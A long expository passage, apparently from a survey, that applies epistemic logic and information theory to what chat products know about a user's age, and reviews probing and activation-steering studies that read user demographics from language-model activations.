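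The muddy children puzzle shows why common knowledge can matter. Two children each see mud on the other's forehead but cannot see their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can tell if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each then reasons that the other would have said yes if they had seen a clean forehead, so when the father asks again, both say yes. If he had told each child privately, without the other noticing, neither could have worked it out.

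An assistant would need common knowledge of a user's age only if several components had to act on it at exactly the same moment. It usually doesn't matter if the chat model starts following the rules for teenagers a second after the account service does. For such cases, Halpern and Moses define weaker versions of common knowledge that real systems can achieve, such as one that allows a delay up to a fixed limit. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) instead redefines common knowledge so that economists and computer scientists can use it in changing systems where the traditional kind does not arise.

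### Calculating what the product knows about the 17-year-old

Assume for now that both records in the lease example are accurate and up to date, and that the user is one of the two children on the family plan. Let *p* be "the user is under 18".

- The memory store's note leaves the ages {17, 18}. Since *p* is false at 18, the store does not know *p*.
- The account service's record leaves {17, 19}. Since *p* is false at 19, the account service does not know *p*.
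- Together they leave {17, 18} ∩ {17, 19} = {17}, where ∩ means "the ages in both sets". Since *p* is true at 17, the two components have distributed knowledge of *p*.

The chat model has only the copied note, so it is also left with {17, 18}. Adding it to the group doesn't change the intersection, and neither does adding the classifier, whose score excludes no age. Adding a member never reduces a group's distributed knowledge, because a new member can only remove possibilities.

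Halpern and Moses use the term *fact discovery* for turning distributed knowledge into knowledge that some member has. Here, one message from the account service to the chat model would be enough: "The children on this plan are 17 and 19." Once the harness puts this message in the context, the chat model can rule out every age but 17, so it knows that the user is under 18. "The user is not 18" would work equally well and reveal less about the family. The account service can truthfully send it, since neither child is 18. Neither the number of children on the plan nor the classifier's score would help.

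The result depends on how old the records can be. If a note can be up to a year old, the user may have left school since, and the note only narrows the user's age to {17, 18, 19}. Combined with the family plan, it leaves {17, 19}, so the components no longer have distributed knowledge that the user is a minor, and the same message would not be enough for the chat model to determine whether the user is one. Adding dates to the notes could fix this. Fagin and colleagues leave the choice of possible runs to the person who designs or analyses the system, so an analyst has to find out how old the notes can be before relying on the calculation.

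If the components lack distributed knowledge of the user's age, exchanging messages will usually not produce it. Fagin and colleagues discuss this principle, the *conservation of implicit knowledge*, in their 1986 paper ("implicit" was then a name for distributed knowledge). It holds if the components first observe the world and then only communicate about what they observed. It can fail if a message's delivery depends on the fact in question. For example, if Alice sends Bob "Hello" over a line that may be broken, Bob learns from its arrival that the line works, which neither knew before. Similarly, an assistant might learn something about the user if a notification that parental controls would block gets through. Without such a dependence, the product has to get new information from outside, for instance by asking the user.

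### Information that neither part contains

Each record in the lease example gives some information about the user's age. Two records can also determine a fact about a user even if neither gives any information about it alone. Suppose a company encrypts one attribute, X, which is 1 if the user is under 18 and 0 if not, and suppose half its users are under 18. For each user it draws a random key R, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then computes Y, which is 0 if X and R are the same and 1 if they differ. One server stores Y and another stores R. There are four equally likely cases:

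| Case | Attribute X | Key R | Encrypted value Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. At the start, X has two equally likely values, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning that Y is 1 leaves cases 2 and 3. X is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit. The same happens if Y is 0, so I(X; Y) = 0. The company drew the key without regard to X, so I(X; R) = 0 as well. But Y and R together identify the case, which leaves no uncertainty about X, so I(X; Y, R) = 1.

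Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two sources give about something into four nonnegative amounts. Two are the information *unique* to each source, *redundancy* is the information both supply, and *synergy* is the information available only from combining them. The total from one source alone is its unique information plus the redundancy. In the encryption example both totals are 0, so the unique information and the redundancy must also be 0, and the whole bit is synergy. According to *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), researchers do not agree on how to measure redundancy and synergy in general, but this does not affect the example, because the result follows from the four amounts being nonnegative.

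The lease example is less extreme. Suppose the ages 17, 18 and 19 are equally likely at first, the note shows only whether the age is 19, and the family plan shows only whether it is 18. The table compares the two examples in bits.

| What one wants to know | From one part | From the other part | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encrypted attribute | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the user in the lease example is under 18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
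| That user's exact age | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.58 |

The two records together give 0.42 bits more about whether the user is under 18 than the sum of their separate contributions, so at least that much is synergy. For the user's exact age, the separate contributions add up to more than the total because they overlap, but there can still be synergy. Williams and Beer work through a case with the same structure and find a third of a bit of synergy alongside 0.58 bits of redundancy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that an older measure, co-information, gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, so it can hide synergy. Williams and Beer's synergy figure depends on their way of measuring redundancy, which *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* criticises.

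The encryption example proves that a system can contain a fact that none of its parts contains. Investigators could examine either server alone for as long as they liked and still do no better than chance at guessing whether a user was under 18. Searching each component separately and finding nothing therefore doesn't show that the product has no information about the user's age. The example does not prove that the product knows the age, because the two numbers have no effect on anything if no program ever reads both servers.

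It also shows that comparing the ages each component leaves open can miss distributed knowledge. Each server alone leaves both values of X open, so the intersection of the two sets of values still contains both. Finding the distributed knowledge requires intersecting the sets of complete cases. If Y and R are both 1, the first server leaves cases 2 and 3 open, and the second leaves cases 2 and 4 open. Only case 2 is in both sets, so X is 0.

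### Logical consequences and awareness

By this definition, a component that knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. Fagin and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the rules of chess would then know whether White has a winning strategy.

Public-key encryption is a more practical example. The encryption method is public, and only one original message fits what an eavesdropper intercepts, so the definition counts the eavesdropper as knowing the message even if decoding it would take an impractical amount of computing. By contrast, someone who intercepts Y in the earlier encryption example does not know X under any definition. Knowledge in this sense therefore depends on whether the information is present, regardless of how hard it is to extract.

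Fagin and Halpern's *logic of awareness* is one remedy. For each component and situation, it adds a list of the propositions of which the component is aware. Aᵢ*p* means that *p* is on component *i*'s list. The earlier notion, Kᵢ*p*, becomes *implicit knowledge*. *Explicit knowledge*, Xᵢ*p*, requires both:

Xᵢ*p* if and only if Kᵢ*p* and Aᵢ*p*.

Once the chat model has received the message about the family plan, it implicitly knows that the user is under 18 and that the user's age is a prime number. If its list contains only "the user is under 18", it explicitly knows only that. The age classifier's list might contain the same proposition, but the classifier doesn't implicitly know it, so it doesn't explicitly know it either.

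The list can contain any propositions. It can include "*p* or *q*" but leave out "*q* or *p*", which would suit a program that tries the alternatives in order and sometimes gets stuck on the first. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the logic does not specify what belongs on the list. If a component aware of a sentence must also be aware of its parts, then a component that explicitly knows *p* and "if *p* then *q*" must explicitly know *q*, and much of the original problem returns. Fagin and colleagues consider this requirement unsuitable for programs with limited computing power.

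*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) proposes a stricter logic in which awareness and implicit knowledge together are not enough for explicit knowledge. Under this logic, a chat model could be able to consider whether the user is under 18 and have the information that settles the question, but still lack explicit knowledge of the answer because it has not connected that information to the question.

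### Computing and using what one knows

The original definition does not require a component to compute what it knows. Analysts attribute the knowledge from outside, and the component may be unable to answer a question about it. Fagin and colleagues therefore also define *algorithmic knowledge*, in which the component's local state includes a program that takes a proposition and the component's data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The component algorithmically knows the proposition if the program returns "Yes".

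Such a program can be wrong, so algorithmic knowledge is, strictly speaking, a kind of belief unless the program is *sound*. A sound program returns "Yes" only if the component has implicit knowledge of the proposition, and "No" only if the component lacks that knowledge. A program that returns "Yes" to "Is the user under 18?" whenever the classifier's score is above 0.6 is not sound, because some of those accounts belong to adults. A program that matches the school note with the family plan is sound if the records are reliable. But a component can have algorithmic knowledge that the product never uses, because no other component queries it.

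Experiments on people and language models show that groups often fail to use their distributed knowledge even when their members can talk to one another. In a *hidden profile* task, the experimenter divides the decisive facts among the members so that only the combined facts favour the right answer. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites an analysis of 65 studies of human groups. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone already had than on facts only one member had, and they were far less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had complete information.

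Li, Naito and Shirado ran similar tests on 15 language models in the HiddenBench benchmark. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that groups of models with the facts divided among them were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling information, according to *Consilience* (2026). So exchanging messages might not be enough for either a chat model or an agent in charge of the account data to infer that the user is 17. A short program that intersects the two sets of ages would be more dependable.

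### Scores and probabilities

A score of 0.7, or even 0.99, does not amount to knowledge under the original definition, because it is compatible with the user being an adult. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) uses a more lenient notion, knowledge to degree *r*, where *r* is the lowest probability that counts. With a score of 0.7, the classifier knows to degree 0.6 that the user is under 18, but not to degree 0.8.

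With a threshold below 1, a component that knows two facts may not know what follows from them together. Suppose 70 of 100 accounts belong to school pupils, 40 of whom are under 18, and the other 30 accounts belong to adults who have left school. The probability that a user is at school is 0.7. "If the user is at school, the user is under 18" is false only for the 30 adult pupils, so its probability is also 0.7. But the probability that the user is under 18 is 0.4. If the implication were certain, the conclusion would be at least as probable as "the user is at school". A component still knows, to the same degree, whatever follows logically from a single proposition it knows.

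Pooling probabilities takes more information than intersecting sets. Suppose 20% of all accounts belong to minors. A score of 0.7 raises the odds that the user is a minor from 1:4 to 7:3, a factor of about 9.3. If the family plan alone makes it equally likely that the user is 17 or 19, applying the same factor gives odds of 9.3:1, or a probability of about 90%, that the user is 17.

That figure is probably too high. It assumes that the classifier distinguishes 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds as well as it distinguishes minors from adults, but most adults are much older than 19 and easier to tell from teenagers. It also assumes that, among users of the same age, the score is independent of the family plan. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* uses a pooling rule with the same kind of independence assumption and tests the rule on tasks designed to violate that assumption by a known amount.

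The calculation also requires the 20% starting figure to show how much the score adds. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) therefore has separate symbols for a component's prior probability, at time 0, and its current probability.

### Choosing a kind of group knowledge

Once the analyst has specified the components, their local states and the possible runs, the definitions give exact answers. The table shows these answers for "the user is under 18" in the three versions of the lease example, assuming accurate records.

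| Kind of knowledge | Records stay apart | Program stores "17" on the account | Chat model also receives "17" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some component knows | No | Yes | Yes |
| The chat model knows | No | No | Yes |
| Every component knows | No | No | No |
| Common knowledge | No | No | No |

No theorem determines which row corresponds to "the product knows". If distributed knowledge were enough, the product would know the user's age even while the records stay separate. A company would also know everything that follows from all its databases combined, including facts that would take centuries to compute. Requiring every component to know would be too strict, since the product might not count as knowing even if it restricted the account and answered the question about the lease correctly.

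Halpern and Moses suggest choosing among the definitions by asking what the knowledge is needed for. The account service must know that the user is under 18 to restrict the account for a known minor. The chat model must know the user's age to answer the question about the lease without asking for it. Distributed knowledge is not enough for either task, but it does mean that a matching program would work with the data the engineers already have. If they rely on the classifier's score instead, they must also choose a threshold, because the definitions do not supply one.

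## Probing studies: reading user attributes from a model's activations

Under Halpern and Moses's definition, a chat model knows whatever its context implies, even if the model has never inferred it. To find out what a model has inferred about a user, researchers have to examine its activations. Most train a *linear probe* to predict one attribute, such as the user's age group. In the founding study, probes identified the correct age group for 98% of users. Garg (2026) has since shown in *How High Is 0.6?* that a program that only counts words and letter sequences does equally well on the same conversations.

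### How a linear probe works

Researchers start with conversations whose users have known attributes. They run each conversation through the language model, which processes text in a stack of layers, and save the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, these activations are a list of 2,880 numbers.

The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For two groups, such as minors and adults, it turns the total into a probability:

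probability of "minor" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, w·h the sum of their products and b the constant. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the probe had weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. For activations of 1.5 and 1, the total is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and the probability is about 0.88.

Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant until its probabilities fit the known attributes, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on held-out conversations and compare its accuracy with chance, such as the accuracy of always naming the largest group. They usually repeat this at every layer, because the middle and later layers tend to work better than the first ones.

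Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful predictor could learn to infer a user's age by itself from traces of the text in the activations, and its success would reveal little about the language model. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Its weights also define a direction in activation space along which "minor" becomes more probable, and researchers can push the activations in that direction to steer the model.

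Where in the conversation a study reads the activations also matters. Many studies add a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and read the activations there. That sentence may itself cause the model to infer an age. Reading the activations at the end of the user's own message is a better test of what the model computes in ordinary use.

### The founding study and its dashboard

Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard published the founding study in 2024. They probed the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Few real conversations come with such labels, so the team had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with an assigned attribute. By Garg's count, this produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. The team's *reading probes*, which read the activations after an added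 prompt about the user, were right 94% to 98% of the time. Its *control probes*, which read them at the end of the user's message and supplied the directions for steering, were right 91% to 96% of the time.

The team also built a dashboard that displayed the estimates beside the chat during the conversation and let people change them. Participants in a user study valued seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies and increased their sense of control. Their reactions support offering such a display, but they are not evidence that the probes had found a judgement about the user, because a display driven by word counts might have looked just as convincing.

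In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the work to several open chat models and again found directions for the four attributes. They also tested their probes, trained only on role-played conversations, on comments by real Reddit users who had reported their own gender. The probes correctly identified the gender of 89.5% of these users. This test is harder than the original because the probes can't rely on GPT-3.5's writing habits to classify Reddit comments. However, a classifier trained on the role-players' words might also do well on Reddit, and the poster that reports the figure doesn't include this comparison.

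The follow-up also measured the effect of single words by deleting a word from the user's message and recording how far the probe's prediction moved. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar tests with small changes of wording. Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" changed the model's estimate of the user's social class in 6 of 10 pairs of messages, while adding a budget term such as "cheapest" changed it in 1 of 16. Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because it requires separating subtle clues about the user from variables correlated with them.

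### Names, occupations and possessions

One way to separate them is to train a probe on one kind of clue and test it on another. For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each dialogue also mentioned someone with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich," so a probe that only detected the word "rich" would misclassify many users. The dialogues were in several languages, and another 500 prompts disclosed nothing about the user.

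They tested four open models and reported the *AUC*, the probability that a probe gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC was above 0.98 for all three attributes in the three larger models and above 0.92 in the smallest, OLMo2-1B. These scores alone establish little, because the users had stated these attributes.

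The same probes, without further training, then received messages in which users gave only a name, an occupation or a preference:

| Clue in the user's message | What Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probe's reading with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First name | The gender that usually goes with the name in US census records | AUC 0.989 (Magistral) |
| Last name | The race for which the name is most typical in those records | AUC 0.984 (Magistral) |
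| Occupation | Share of women in that occupation | Rank correlation 0.785 to 0.866 in the three larger models |
| Occupation | Hourly wage in that occupation | Rank correlation 0.396 to 0.701 in the same models |
| Cars, food, music and other items | Which of two items Americans associate more with a gender or race | Same order for 80.3% of pairs (GPT-OSS) |

The probes must have learned from the language model that Molly is usually a woman's name and that most nurses are women, because no dialogue in their training data taught them either fact. The model must have encoded this information along roughly the same direction as the statement "I'm a woman." For OLMo, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could also search the model's training text. The probe's reading for a user in a given occupation was more male when men practised that occupation more often in the text, with a correlation of 0.795 across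 occupations.

It is less clear that the model attributes the gender to the user. The word "nurse" could push the activations towards "woman" whoever the nurse is, and all the messages about occupations were in the first person. Comparing "I'm a nurse" with "my neighbour is a nurse" would help settle this. The probes did handle sentences like one in which a pregnant user describes a poor Black man who gave up his seat, so they can distinguish the user from other people, at least when the text describes both.

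These readings are also stereotypes, even when they match the statistics. A male nurse would get the same reading as a female nurse. If the reading reflects a belief about the user, that belief would be false for him, and true for her only because she is typical of her occupation.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then imitated a product's memory by placing a note about the user's favourite sport in the hidden instructions. GPT-5 had refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". When the note named a sport that the probes linked to men, it gave advice, and chose the stereotypically male occupation from a pair 82.7% of the time. Outside researchers cannot read GPT-5's activations, so the experiment does not connect this behaviour to a direction in them.

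### Stereotyped clues against the user's own statement

A user's interests may also suggest a different attribute from the one they state. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates to study this. They objected that the chatbots role-playing users in the founding study had conveyed age or gender mostly through stereotypes, which made it impossible to separate a stereotype's effect from that of the attribute itself. In their own data, a user either states an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or only gives a greeting, then asks for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics are either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

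They trained the probes only on the opening introductions and included a "no information" class for plain greetings. In all three models tested, the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers. They then applied the same probes later in the conversations.

When users had stated an attribute and then kept to neutral topics, the probes could usually still read it at the end of the conversation. Accuracy stayed above 90% for every attribute in Llama 3.1 8B, but fell to 67% for age in OLMo 2 7B. When users had stated nothing, stereotyped topics shifted the probes' readings toward the stereotype. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe classed the user as Asian in 7.4% of cases after neutral conversations and in 98.8% after conversations with stereotypically Asian content. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

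The stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. For several groups in Gemma, including users who had said they were white or non-binary, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of conversations and the stated group in 23.9% to 39.3%. In Llama, the probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Yet when users who had stated nothing asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. A chat model could thus correctly repeat what a user had said while its activations leaned towards a different group.

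Part of this may have a simpler explanation. After six rounds about miso soup and similar topics, the activations will contain a good deal about Asia, and a probe trained only on short introductions may classify this as information about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues also used a measure that needs no trained probe. They completed the sentence "I think the race of this user is" with each group in turn and compared the probabilities the model gave to the endings. This too showed strong effects of stereotypes, which counts against the simpler explanation. Steering the activations towards the group a user had stated made that group the most likely ending in more than 77% of conversations, but steering them towards "no information" often led to more mentions of the stereotyped group.

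In neutral conversations with no clue about age, the readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". This is a warning for anyone who wants to detect minors this way, because a reading of "child" could come from applying a probe to longer conversations than those it was trained on. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that the scores of probes trained on explicit statements fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations.

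### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Judging a probe's score requires knowing how well a predictor could do without the language model. Garg therefore compares each score with a *floor* and a *ceiling*. The floor is how well one can predict the attribute from a simple description of the input, such as its word counts, and the ceiling is how well one could predict it from the complete input. No probe can beat the ceiling, because activations are computed from the input and cannot contain more information about the attribute than the input does.

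T is a quantity such as age in years, O is the simple description, and I is the complete input. Var(T) is the variance of T, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains in T when we know O.

- floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)
- ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)
- headroom = ceiling − floor
- share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / headroom

If users' ages have a variance of 100, and knowing the word counts reduces it to 40 on average, the floor is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6. A probe that scores 0.6 would do no better than the word counts alone. Raw scores aren't directly comparable across datasets. On one dataset of gene activity that Garg examined, a probe scored 0.81 against a floor of 0.60, and on another, a probe scored 0.57 against a floor of 0.13. The ceiling was 0.97 for both, so the probes recovered similar shares of the gap between floor and ceiling, 57% and 52%.

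For attributes that sort users into groups, Garg uses accuracy in place of explained variance. The best possible accuracy on the Harvard team's conversations is unknown, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1. The floor comes from a classifier that uses no language model. It learns from labelled conversations how the frequencies of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters relate to each group.

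| Attribute | Chance | Floor, with 95% interval | Reading probe | Control probe | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The probes score well above chance, but Garg could not distinguish any improvement over the floor from noise. Every reading probe falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. With so little headroom, the share recovered is unstable. It is 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education, even though both reading probes are within two percentage points of the floor. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores here.

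In a further test, a classifier that received only the user's messages did about as well as one that also received the chatbot's replies, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote. Garg also trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, which suggests that part of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's way of playing a child or a woman. Running the probes on this split would be an easy way to improve the original test, because they would have between 0.10 and 0.24 of room to outperform the classifier.

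### Why the accuracies leave the question open

A probe score of about 0.98 cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat represents its user, because the score is equally likely whether or not the model has drawn a conclusion about the user. A probe should score that high if the model has concluded from a conversation that the user is a child. But it will score just as high if the model has drawn no conclusion and its activations merely preserve the fact that the text contains words such as "teacher" and "homework", since the probe can learn from the labelled conversations that these words go with children, as Garg's classifier did.

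For the same reason, it cannot show that the model lacks a user model. Even a model with a perfect user model could have beaten the word counts by only 0.02. Garg draws the same conclusion and attributes the problem to the data. The role-players wrote their conversations to display an attribute, so the attribute was visible in the text.

The accuracies do not show whether the language model had already linked "homework" to the age of the person it was talking to, or whether the probe made that link with the help of the labels. Defenders of the original study could fairly object that people also judge a stranger's age by wording, and that a user model has to be built from something, but this does not settle where the link was made. Garg acknowledges that the full text could in principle be recovered from a detailed enough description of its wording. The floor measures what a classifier can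 learn from that description with a limited set of labelled examples, and a better classifier could raise it.

Some probes of other subjects pass the test. Marks and Tegmark, whose work on true and false statements Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. Garg's word-based classifier scored 0.49 on that transfer, no better than chance, whereas the published probes scored 0.97. The results for Othello-GPT are mixed. A classifier given the player who placed each disc, but not the rule by which discs change colour, got 80% of squares right. A linear probe for "black, white or empty" did worse. But a linear probe for "mine, theirs or empty", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom.

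By this standard, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results for names are better evidence than the Harvard team's accuracies, even though the scores are similar. A word-based classifier trained on "I'm a woman" would have learned almost nothing useful for classifying "My name's Molly". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not compute a floor for the transfer, but it would probably have been near chance.

### Data that could settle it

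Real conversations with self-reported attributes avoid the problem of role-players who advertise who they are. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used two collections of such conversations. One has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 with 1,220 people in India and the United States. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured them by *F1*, a score that falls when a probe misses members of a group or assigns others to it.

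The probes mostly beat guessing in some of the later layers, but only slightly. The best F1 scores were around 40 out of 100 when the probes chose among all the groups, and around 70 when they chose between two groups of equal size. Directly asking Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, worked little better. For only two of the seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, did it do better than always naming the largest group.

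Even these modest scores may reflect the topic of conversation rather than a judgement about the user. Younger participants were more likely to talk about looking for a job, so a probe that detected only this topic would do better than chance on age. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing and with always guessing the largest group. A baseline that used only the words of the same conversations would show whether the activations add any information beyond the topic.

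*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using a model's answers rather than its activations. Llama-3.3-70B received real chat histories from which the researchers had removed everything users disclosed about themselves. It scored 0.86 for the user's country, while XGBoost, a conventional classifier, scored 0.52. Their respective scores were 0.76 and 0.64 for gender, and 0.51 and 0.48 for age. The large model's general knowledge thus helped a great deal with country but hardly at all with age, the attribute that matters in the lease example.

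A useful test case is one where the text determines the attribute but the wording doesn't reveal it. If the text had no clues at all, a probe would have nothing to find. Suppose a user writes in December 2026, "I was born the day Obama took office." Obama took office on 20 January 2009, so the user is 17. A word-based classifier could not infer this unless its training data included the phrase with a label, but a language model given the current date could. A probe trained on quite different clues and tested on many sentences like this one would have plenty of room to outperform the word-based classifier.

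Such a dataset should also include sentences in which the landlord or a sister was born that day, to check whether the probe distinguishes the user from other people. It would need finer age groups too. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2025 study, "teenager" covers ages 11 to 19, so even a perfect probe would put the 17-year-old and the 19-year-old sibling in the same group.

### What a successful reading shows about location

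If a probe passes all these tests at layer 20, researchers know that a weighted sum can extract information about the user's age from that layer's activations, but not whether later layers use that information. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. When messages were signed with a man's or a woman's name, probes identified the name's gender with an accuracy of up to 0.717, at layer 5, but the names had no effect on the model's outputs.

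Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar gap in Mistral-7B when the model simulated survey respondents. Robbani compared 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, and found that in some parts of the model, groups with similar opinions in real surveys also had similar activations. For most kinds of group, the match remained after Robbani controlled for how similar the groups' names were. But the model made almost no use of this information about how the groups differ, since replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed its predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error.

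Information that a probe fails to find in one part of a model may still be present in another. Robbani first read the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results. For groups defined by religion and political party, its best correlation with the surveys was 0.26. Single *attention heads*, the small units within a layer that carry information from one token to another, reached 0.50 to 0.52, even after a correction for picking the best of more than a thousand heads.

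In a layered product, the source of the information is also uncertain. If a probe classifies the user with the lease as a teenager, the activations may reflect the stored note about the final school year, the user's own wording, or both. Researchers could rerun the conversation without the note to find out. If the probe finds nothing, the product may still have that information in the family plan, where no probe of the activations can detect it.

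Engineers could also build a probe into the product as another age classifier, with activations as its input, and let the harness act on its output. The harness might then apply the restrictions for teenagers to the account based on information that the chat model had computed but never used in a reply.

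## Intervention studies: changing what a model represents about its user

A probe built into a product might read a user's age correctly even if the chat model didn't use that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the replies change. If they shift the activations from "minor" towards "adult" and the model stops suggesting that a parent co-sign the lease, some later step in the computation must depend on what they changed.

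Viegas (2024), a member of the Harvard team behind the founding study, asked in a talk whether a chatbot's output depends on a world model or a "word model". When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce", a probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The language model may also represent the user as wealthy and recommend expensive hotels for that reason. Or it may recommend them because of a word association with the car's name, in which case the probe has detected a by-product. Steering, which her team tried on Llama-2-Chat, helps distinguish these possibilities because it changes the model's activations but not the user's words.

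In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) treated the background a model infers for a user as a hidden step between prompt and reply. They assumed that researchers could not change this step directly, so they devised an indirect way to estimate its effect. More recent studies instead edit the activations of open models. These studies need careful controls because any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its replies.

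### Revealed belief

Researchers need a way to tell what a model represents about a user before they can claim to have changed it. They can't infer this from the user's real age, for example, because the model may be wrong about it. Asking the model is also unreliable, because developers often train models not to guess at personal attributes.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research lab Transluce, proposed a standard based on behaviour. They continue a conversation with several follow-up requests whose answers depend on the user attribute being tested. To test for nationality, they might ask where to renew a driving licence. If the model directs the user to an office in Tokyo, its answer presupposes that the user lives in Japan. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value each answer presupposes,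 and the average of these judgements is the first model's *revealed belief*. Interpretivists about belief would find this standard appealing, since it attributes whatever belief makes sense of the answers.

Choi and colleagues then set two tests for any method that claims to read the user model from activations:

- *Consistency*: the method's reading of the activations matches the revealed belief.
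- *Control*: when someone edits the activations so that the reading changes from "female" to "male", the revealed belief changes to "male" as well.

They also measure alignment, which is their term for how closely the reading and the behaviour agree during an edit. They concede that a method could pass both tests without finding the model's "true" representation of the user, and that there may not be a well-defined one.

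### A decoder that answers questions about activations

A linear probe gives one number for one attribute. Choi and colleagues instead trained a *decoder*, a copy of the language model that receives activations from a conversation and a question in plain words, such as which nationality the model assigns to the user. They made decoders for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

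Choi and colleagues' training data covered 80 user attributes, from marital status to exercise frequency, each with between 3 and 20 possible values. In each example, hidden instructions reveal an attribute, such as that the user exercises a few times a month. The user then asks a question whose answer depends on it, such as how many calories to eat. The researchers kept only the examples in which the model's reply presupposed the intended value, which left about a fifth of them for the smaller model and about a quarter for the larger one.

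The decoder received activations only from the user's question, not from the hidden instructions. The lease example has the same structure, because the note about the final school year is in the hidden part of the context and the question about the lease doesn't mention school. If a decoder could read "in the final school year" from the activations over that question, the model would have carried the information from the note to the question before anyone asked about the school year.

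Choi and colleagues also tried the decoders on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had filled in a survey about themselves. The smaller model's decoder identified a user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder was better at predicting the model's revealed belief, the gender it would assume the user to be, which it matched 73% of the time. It also matched that belief more often than a linear probe trained on the genders in the survey. For the larger model, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time, while asking directly was right 26% of the time in free form and 6% as multiple choice. Asking a model what it has inferred may therefore work less well as models improve.

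The 73% figure covers only gender, in one small model. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the main character was nearly always a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. They found two requests without a strong gender bias, an imaginary Wikipedia infobox and an obituary, and kept only conversations in which both gave the same answer. They found no usable requests for other attributes or for the larger model. The request itself may produce the belief, because an obituary needs pronouns and a model that had inferred nothing about the user's gender would have to pick one as it wrote.

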